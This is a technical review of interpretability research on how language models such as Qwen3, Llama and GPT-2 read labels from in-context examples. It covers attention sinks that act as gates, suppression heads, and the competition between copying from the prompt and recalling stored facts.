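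*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the attention that does not go to the sink as an implicit gate. The gate equals 1 / (1 + exp(S − log W)), where S is the sink score and W is the total weight of all other positions. In the example, W is 55.3, so the gate is 0.73 for a sink score of 3 and 0.12 for a score of 6. The matching labels always receive 80% of the attention that passes the gate.

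The formula follows from the definition of softmax, but the claim that each head's constants stay the same when the prompt changes is empirical. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on twelve-example prompts with two, three, four or six classes. Only two constants per head can be determined, because r and exp(S) appear only as a sum. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is a lenient test, because it uses only four kinds of prompt and many of the heads give the labels just a few hundredths of their attention.

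The same constants predicted attention on prompts with one example per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama. But they failed on prompts with 18 examples, where the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13 and almost all predictions were too high. With the constants from the worked case, going from 6 matching labels among 12 examples to 9 among 18 should increase the matching labels' share of attention from 59% to 66%. In real readers the share hardly changed. For example, one head in layer 29 gave six matching labels 18% of its attention and nine matching labels 19%.

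A reader's total attention to matching labels thus seems nearly fixed, so each label gets less as examples are added. The attention on the sink is also almost constant, at 34–36% in Qwen's sharpest readers for both prompt lengths. Gao and Gao have no explanation for this constancy. It means that a reader's output need not grow with the number of consistent examples, whereas Bayesian evidence would keep accumulating.

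### The gate that turns reading on

Qwen copies labels reliably only if the prompt repeats some of them. It gives the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. It can also copy a label that occurs only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeat.

The signal starts in layers 1–9, where sixteen "duplicate-token heads" attend from a label to earlier copies of the same label. In layers 20–23, pooling heads spread their attention evenly over the labels and gather this information at the final arrow. There it forms a direction in the residual stream that Gao and Gao call g. Along g, prompts with repeated labels lie at about +18 and matched prompts without repeats at about −21.

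The readers' queries contain g, which lowers the sink's score. When Gao and Gao added g at its natural strength to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's score relative to the matching labels fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats in three readers, so the three-nat drop in the worked case is realistic. A random direction of the same length changed the score by at most 0.2 nats. Adding g also widened the gap between matching and non-matching labels, but only by 0.34 to 0.48 nats, so the gate mainly controls how much the readers copy.

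To test the effect on the answer, Gao and Gao removed the duplicate-token heads and added g by hand. On prompts without repeats, the margin rose by 0.58 nats over the intact model, or by 0.90 at double strength. The layer-29 reader's attention to the sink dropped from 91% to 37%. When they then deleted g from only the queries of twenty readers, the margin rose by less, 0.43 nats, or 0.61 at double strength. Deleting a random direction instead made no difference.

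So only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passes through these readers' queries. Gao and Gao looked for the rest by deleting g from the queries of all heads in the later layers and from the inputs of the MLPs, but found no second route. Other heads may each read g too weakly for this method to detect.

The origin of g is also partly unknown. Removing the duplicate-token heads moved the signal on prompts with repeated labels from +18.3 to −0.3, about half of the distance to the value without repeats, and nobody has traced the other half. Removing sixteen random heads moved the signal by at most 0.7. In a later experiment on new prompts, removing the duplicate-token heads lowered the signal only from +18 to +13, so they may account for less than half of the effect.

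The gate also makes the successful test of the softmax law harder to interpret. With one example per class, no label repeats, so the gate should be closed and the sink's score should be higher than on the prompts used for fitting. The prediction was nearly right for many heads even though it kept that score fixed, which suggests that the gate does not act strongly on all of them.

### Why unused attention needs a sink

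Softmax weights add up to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) considered a simple task where the network must output the average of the tokens so far at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Ran-Milo proved that a one-layer softmax network that does this accurately must put almost all its attention on the first token whenever there is no trigger.

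The argument is by contradiction. If the head gave ordinary tokens a substantial share of its attention, its output could be zero only if it removed their content, and then it could not output their average at the trigger. ReLU attention does not have this problem because all its weights can be zero, and Ran-Milo's trained ReLU networks had no sink.

Gao and Gao expect an attention sink in any transformer that does their task, but this holds only for standard softmax attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a model in which a learned gate on each head's output cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Such a model could switch label reading on and off without a sink.

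In Qwen, a reader that falls back on the sink still copies something that affects the answer. Setting the first position's value to zero in the reader layers lowered the margin by 0.33 nats on prompts without repeated labels, and replacing it with the value from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of sink in vision transformers. Some have values close to zero, so attending to them adds almost nothing. Others pass the same substantial vector to many positions.

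### Many readers, and brakes against the latest label

Removing twenty readers together lowered Qwen's margin by 0.74 nats, about as much as the whole margin, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Gao and Gao explain the large number of readers by noting that no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

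Limited output can't be the only reason, though. Removing seventeen of the twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare-word labels. Multiplying the output of the other three by four still left a drop of 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made matters worse. The removed readers must have carried information that the remaining three lacked.

Another 24 heads, the "brake heads", push against the label that appeared last. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes similar heads, which lower the probability of a token that other heads are copying. Removing these heads raised Qwen's margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads, but it also made the model favour whichever label came last. The readers cause this bias by giving recent labels higher attention scores, with a difference of 0.5 to 0.85 nats from one end of the prompt to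 the other.

The brakes offset the order effect only on average. In the intact model, reordering the examples still moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, also found that recency causes errors. When models failed to use a specific pairing from the prompt, Kim attributed 72.7% of the failures to copying from a recent example.

A lookup of this kind might also give too much influence to a single wrong example. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested the effect of one wrong example with prompts in which all the other examples follow the same hidden rule, such as an arithmetic operation, and the wrong one follows a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average, and it still fell when seven of eight examples were correct. On the arithmetic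 task, when the wrong example caused Qwen3-4B to change a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer followed the wrong example's rule 81% of the time. Both rules were detectable in the middle layers, and the model settled on an answer only near the final layers. Gao and Gao did not test whether their readers and brakes produce this behaviour.

To check how complete their list of heads is, they kept only the listed heads at the final position and replaced the outputs of all the others with typical values. A set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of Qwen's margin. A larger set of 189 of the model's 1,152 heads gave a higher margin than the intact model, partly because many of the omitted heads lower the margin. These heads are enough to find the right label, but they don't reproduce the model's confidence. The test also left all earlier positions intact, so it doesn't show how the model writes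 the keys.

### How the three models differ

Gao and Gao found keys, values, readers and a gate direction in all three models, but the details vary.

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader layers | 21–29 of 36 | 21–29 of 36 | 14–27 of 28 |
| Effect of changing a class that passes through twenty readers | 57–60% | All of it | 45–54% |
| Heads that encode the query's class | Two carry 40% | Spread out | Spread out |
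| Gate's effect on the margin that passes through the readers' queries | 26–32% | 12–46% | 37–79% |

Llama's gate is weaker than Qwen's. With four examples and no repeated labels, Llama answered with a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen. Llama also has a group of heads that score high on the standard test for induction heads but keep the readers' attention on the sink. Removing these heads raised the margin by about one nat.

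The link between repeated labels and the gate is well supported only in Qwen. Removing the duplicate-token heads shifted the gate signal in the expected direction in every model, but in SmolLM3 it also raised the margin by 0.90 nats. Adding g afterwards reduced that rise to 0.69, although opening the gate should raise the margin. Gao and Gao suggest that removing these heads also removes other information they carry.

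### When training produces a gate

A gate would not help a network if copying a label were always right. Gao and Gao tested this by training small transformers from scratch, each with four layers and 3.4 million parameters. Each "sentence" was three artificial words that shared exactly one of eight classes. The labels changed from prompt to prompt, so the networks had to look them up.

In one training set, labels repeated in half of the prompts, and in another they repeated in all of them. The matching example always gave the right answer in both sets, and the networks learned the lookup without a gate. They answered prompts with repeated and unique labels equally well, and steering them along the direction from "repeated" to "unique" had no effect.

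In a third training set, the correct answer on prompts without repeats was a random label that did not appear in the examples, so copying increased the loss unless a label repeated. Four of five networks learned the task, and all four treated prompts with and without repeats differently. The table gives their margins in nats before and after a push along the learned direction, with a random push of equal length for comparison.

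| Network | Repeated labels | Pushed towards "unique" | Random push | Unique labels | Pushed towards "repeated" | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| B | 9.0 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| C | 8.7 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| D | 8.7 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

In network B, the direction both opened and closed the gate. In A it only closed the gate, in C it only opened it, and in D it had little effect either way. The direction is therefore part of the signal, but not all of it, in most of these networks.

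This agrees with the results on memorised Markov chains, where networks did not switch strategy for unfamiliar chains because no training sequence rewarded doing so. A label that occurs once in ordinary text may be weak evidence of a fixed mapping, but this is only a plausible explanation for pretrained models, because Gao and Gao did not change a language model's training text to test it.

In OLMo-2, a model family with saved versions from different points in training, the abilities appeared in sequence. The earliest versions could already copy a repeated label. Withholding a label when none repeats came next, and choosing the label by class came last. The one-billion-parameter model never learned to choose by class, while the seven-billion-parameter model had learned to do so by 630 billion training tokens.

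*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports a similar delay in another task, where the model must name the person mentioned once, not the one mentioned twice. Early in training, copying heads pushed a 160-million-parameter model toward the repeated name, so it chose correctly only 32% of the time. Accuracy recovered as the model developed a head that suppresses the repeated name. Gao and Gao did not track their brakes during training, so nobody knows whether these also form late.

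### Labels with a meaning of their own

If the labels are ordinary words, the mapping in the prompt can contradict their meaning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped labels such as "positive" and "negative" in the examples but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the prompt should score below 50%. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for one large model, text-davinci-002, but changed little for small models. With meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which also suggests that the small models had relied on the meaning of the words.

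Earlier researchers concluded that the ability to override word meaning emerges as models get larger. Later results are more mixed. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned swapped labels on some tasks. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave an instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters eight examples with swapped labels, and about half of its answers on two sentiment tasks followed the swapped labels.

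Gao and Gao measured the pull of the examples and the pull of word meaning separately. They ran each prompt once with the natural labels, such as "animal" and "food", and once with the labels swapped, always counting the label that fits the examples as correct. Half the sum of the two margins is the pull of the examples, and half the difference is the pull of word meaning. For Qwen3-4B, the margins were 5.40 nats with natural labels and 0.35 with swapped labels, which give pulls of 2.87 and 2.52. The table shows the same measurements for four sizes of Qwen3, and the summed effect of the heads that reduce the pull of word meaning.

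| Parameters | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | Pull of the examples | Pull of word meaning | Brakes on word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.03 |

Both pulls grow with model size, but the pull of the examples grows faster. The larger model can follow swapped labels without any new component. Even the smallest model has readers, brakes and a working gate direction, and the gate's effect does not increase steadily with size. Gao and Gao therefore attribute the change to a shift in the balance between the two pulls.

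They also point out that the brakes on word meaning increase with the margin on exchanged labels. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they tested 640 heads in each of the two larger models but only 288 in each of the smaller ones, and the brakes did not get stronger relative to the pull they oppose. Their summed effect was 1.3 to 1.6 times the remaining pull of word meaning at every size, and the ratio was highest in the smallest model.

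Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, left the balance between the examples and word meaning almost unchanged in Qwen3-4B, raising the pull of the examples to 7.30 nats and that of word meaning to 6.75. The 189 heads from the base model still preserved 79% of the examples' pull, while a random set of the same size preserved none. Jerry Wei and colleagues had found that instruction-tuned versions of Google's PaLM models were less able to follow swapped labels than the originals, so the effect of this training may depend on the model or the method.

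## Copying from the prompt or recalling a stored fact

A prompt can contradict a stored fact, just as it can contradict the meaning of a label. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a language model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple" from training. The two rules predict different tokens, so the model's answer shows which one prevailed.

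Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced both answers through GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. For each model they used 10,000 prompts of this form, built from a dataset that pairs each fact with a plausible false alternative. GPT-2 small ranked the false answer above the true one on 96% of the prompts, and Pythia did so on about 70%.

### Where the two answers gain strength

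The study's main tool was the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to give every token a score, called a logit. In GPT-2's early layers, the true answer's score was highest at the subject ("iPhone"), and the false answer's was highest at the word "Google". In later layers, both scores were highest at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. There, both rose from below 1 to about 15, and the false answer scored higher than the true one after the fifth layer. Attention contributed more to this gap than the MLPs did.

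A few heads had most of the influence. Several in layers 7 to 10 strongly favoured the false answer. Two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, contributed about 70% of the effect favouring the true answer. These two also attended mainly to "Google", but they lowered its score rather than raising the score of "Apple". McDougall and colleagues had already studied head 7 in layer 10 as a suppressor of copying. When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

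They then multiplied the attention that these two heads paid to the false answer by five, which also multiplied whatever the heads copied from that position by five. GPT-2 gave the true answer on 50% of the prompts, up from 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised the share from 30% to 50%. This is strong evidence that the heads can change which answer the model gives. But the multiplication came after the softmax, so a weight of 0.5 became 2.5, which can't happen in an ordinary run. The experiment therefore doesn't show that differences in this attention determine the answer when the model runs normally.

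Both models also gave the true answer more often when the two answers were similar words. In the most similar tenth of the prompts, Pythia did so almost 45% of the time. This may be because similar words have similar vectors in the output layer, so a head that raises one word's score also raises the other's.

### What held up in 2025

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* and found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to use only facts that the model recalls correctly when nothing contradicts them, but GPT-2 small recalled just 5,179 of its 10,000 facts. After they corrected this, the main results held for both models. Attention still mattered more than the MLPs, and a few heads in the later layers still had most of the influence.

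The claim that the subject position holds the fact was less well supported. It failed in Pythia, and in GPT-2 it seems to depend on the choice of prompts. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and most of these required naming the company that made a product. Product names such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" contain the answer. On prompts about arts and entertainment, neither answer was strong at the subject position.

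Some of the apparent recall may therefore have been copying from the product's name. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked this by splitting the original prompts according to whether the subject contained the true answer. The subject contained it in 62% of GPT-2's prompts. With the two heads' attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts. On the rest, it gave the true answer 23% of the time and neither answer 45% of the time. Fewer of Pythia's prompts had the true answer in the subject, and on the prompts without it, the same kind of change raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. So the intervention improves actual recall much less than the original figures suggest.

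In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found no comparable group of specialised heads. Only one head strongly favoured copying. Switching it off raised the share of true answers only from 15% to about 22%, as did multiplying by five the attention of the two heads that most favoured the stored fact. About half of each answer's final score appeared in the last layer. The choice between answers may be spread over more heads in this model, or the logit lens may miss what happens in earlier layers.

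The wording of the prompt also affected GPT-2's answers. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words, and in a separate test they replaced the repeated sentence with a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the true answer, as a share of the times it gave either the true or the false one.

| Prompt | Unmodified model | Attention of the two heads multiplied by five |
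|---|---|---|
| "Review", repeated sentence | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine", repeated sentence | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Assess", repeated sentence | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| "Redefine", question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

The 94% is misleading because the modified model gave neither answer to about a third of the questions. The question set also contained different facts from the other three sets. Campregher and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the facts and changing only the sentences. When they rewrote the first sentence as "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and left the second unchanged, the number of true answers rose from 412 to 2,186 out of 10,000. GPT-2 evidently copies partly because the second sentence repeats the first.

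Larger and newer models are sensitive to wording too. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on false statements about capitals and other facts. In Qwen3-14B, changing a question-and-answer format to "Of course, the capital of …" shifted the share of recalled answers by 95 percentage points.

The effect of the intervention also depended on the subject matter. When Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention by five, the true answer became the more common one in only three subject areas, all related to vehicles, computers or telecommunications.

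### False statements or all copying

The two GPT-2 heads might favour facts by suppressing statements that conflict with what the model has stored, or by suppressing all copying, whether or not the statement is true. Campregher and colleagues tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Amplifying the heads should make "Apple" less likely if they suppress all copying, but not if they suppress only false statements.

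Amplifying the heads reduced the number of true answers. GPT-2's share of true answers fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention by five and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia's share also fell below 70% at a factor of ten, and the model mostly answered "the" or "also" instead. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

General suppression can still produce more true answers, because only copying raises a false statement's score. Suppose copying adds 6 to the score of whatever the prompt states, recall adds 4 to the true answer's score, and a filler word such as "the" scores 2.

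| Suppression of the copied word | Scores after a false statement | Scores after a true statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | False 6, true 4, filler 2 | True 10, filler 2 |
| 3 | False 3, true 4, filler 2 | True 7, filler 2 |
| 9 | False −3, true 4, filler 2 | True 1, filler 2 |

Moderate suppression corrects the false statement and keeps the correct word ranked first after the true one. Strong suppression makes the filler word rank first after a true statement, which resembles what happened in Pythia. The calculation includes no check of whether the statement is true.

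In *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025) instead describe the same heads in GPT-2 as copy regulators that penalise false copies and reward true ones. The two results conflict, because amplifying a head that rewards true copies should make such copies more common. Running both measurements on the same prompts, one subject area at a time, could help resolve the conflict.

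Separating the subject areas matters because a head's role can change between them. In Pythia, Campregher and colleagues found that head 5 in layer 24 favoured the false answer when the answer was a location and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

### When one circuit contains several mechanisms

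The standard way to find a circuit has the same weakness. Researchers score every connection between components on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this method on prompts that call for different mechanisms. They mixed simple additions with questions about which object is in which box, and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

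The researchers judged each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains when only the circuit works normally. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on additions | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Additions | 0.92 | −0.17 |
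| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task failed on the other task's prompts, so the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The mixed circuit still had high faithfulness on both, though 15% of its connections belonged only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 28% to both. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

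Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or the number of people in a story, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. The 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, because a one-way result could also mean that one mechanism includes the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

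None of these tasks involves a conflict between a stored fact and a false statement in the prompt, but Campregher and colleagues' results suggest that the problem also arises in such conflicts. If a model copies in some subject areas and recalls in others, an averaged circuit will contain the heads for both. It won't show what makes the model use one set rather than the other, which is what the circuit should explain.

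As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group prompts by which connections matter for each one, then look for a circuit in each group. This separated the two variants in all 7 of the clearest pairs, but the resulting circuits were clearly specialised in only 4. On the other pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than a random grouping.

### Whether competition is a form of selection

In the simplest reading of Ortu and colleagues' results, the model adds up a score for each answer and outputs the one with the higher total. Copying heads add to the score of "Google", other components add to the score of "Apple", and suppressing heads subtract. On this reading, the model needs no separate step to choose between copying and recalling as rules. The lag circuit, by contrast, selects a lag before it copies, so the rejected lags hardly affect the forecast.

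These two possibilities predict different results when a change to the prompt adds, say, 2 nats of support for the true answer. If the model only adds up scores, the log-odds should shift by 2 nats toward the true answer, whether or not the wording encourages copying. If the model has already selected copying, the extra support should make almost no difference.

Wiegman and colleagues report that amplifying several heads together increases the number of correct answers more than the separate effects would suggest. This doesn't show that the heads interact, because the same result could occur if their effects on the log-odds simply add. For example, if the false answer leads by 3 in log-odds and two heads each reduce the lead by 2, neither head changes the answer alone, but together they do. To test for an interaction, researchers would need to measure the log-odds instead of counting correct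 answers.

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) give the best evidence that choosing between the prompt and stored facts is a separate step from retrieving the answer, in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it. They then patched attention outputs between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Patching layers 12 to 16 at the last position was enough to switch the answer. But when the patch switched the model to the false statement's answer, that answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to carry the choice of source, which later layers use to load the matching answer.

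Minder and colleagues also found a single direction at layer 16 that controls whether the model copies from the prompt or recalls a stored fact. They removed the instruction and set the value along this direction by hand, once for each source. The model gave the right answer both times for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction reached 73% in the version without fine-tuning, so training on the task probably did not create it. But because these experiments use an explicit instruction or a value set by hand, they don't show that a model makes such a choice when the prompt simply contains a false statement.

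Evidence from steering without instructions is less clear. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, computed a steering direction by comparing a model's average state for a question alone with its average state for the same question after a contradictory passage. As they varied the direction's strength, four models shifted gradually between the stored answer and the passage's answer, and some responses in between mixed the two. This gradual shift is consistent with either the addition of scores or a choice that the model can make by degrees. Lou and colleagues call the direction a useful control, not a complete mechanism.

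Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. This timing doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because it would occur whether late heads added competing scores or carried out an earlier choice.

A more decisive experiment would repeat Minder and colleagues' patching without instructions and with different facts in the two prompts. The first prompt could ask about the iPhone in a way that leads the model to recall "Apple". The second could state that the capital of France is London and then begin the sentence again, so that the model copies "London". Researchers would patch middle-layer attention outputs at the last position from the first run into the second. If the model then answered "Paris", the patch must have switched it from copying to recalling, because the first prompt did not involve Paris. If "Apple"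 became more likely instead, the patch had carried over the first prompt's answer.

"Paris" could also win because the patch strengthened the heads that suppress copying, so the researchers would also have to check the heads that copy. If the model had selected recall, the copying heads should add less to the score of "London" than before. If it were only adding up scores, they should add as much as before, and other heads should outweigh them.
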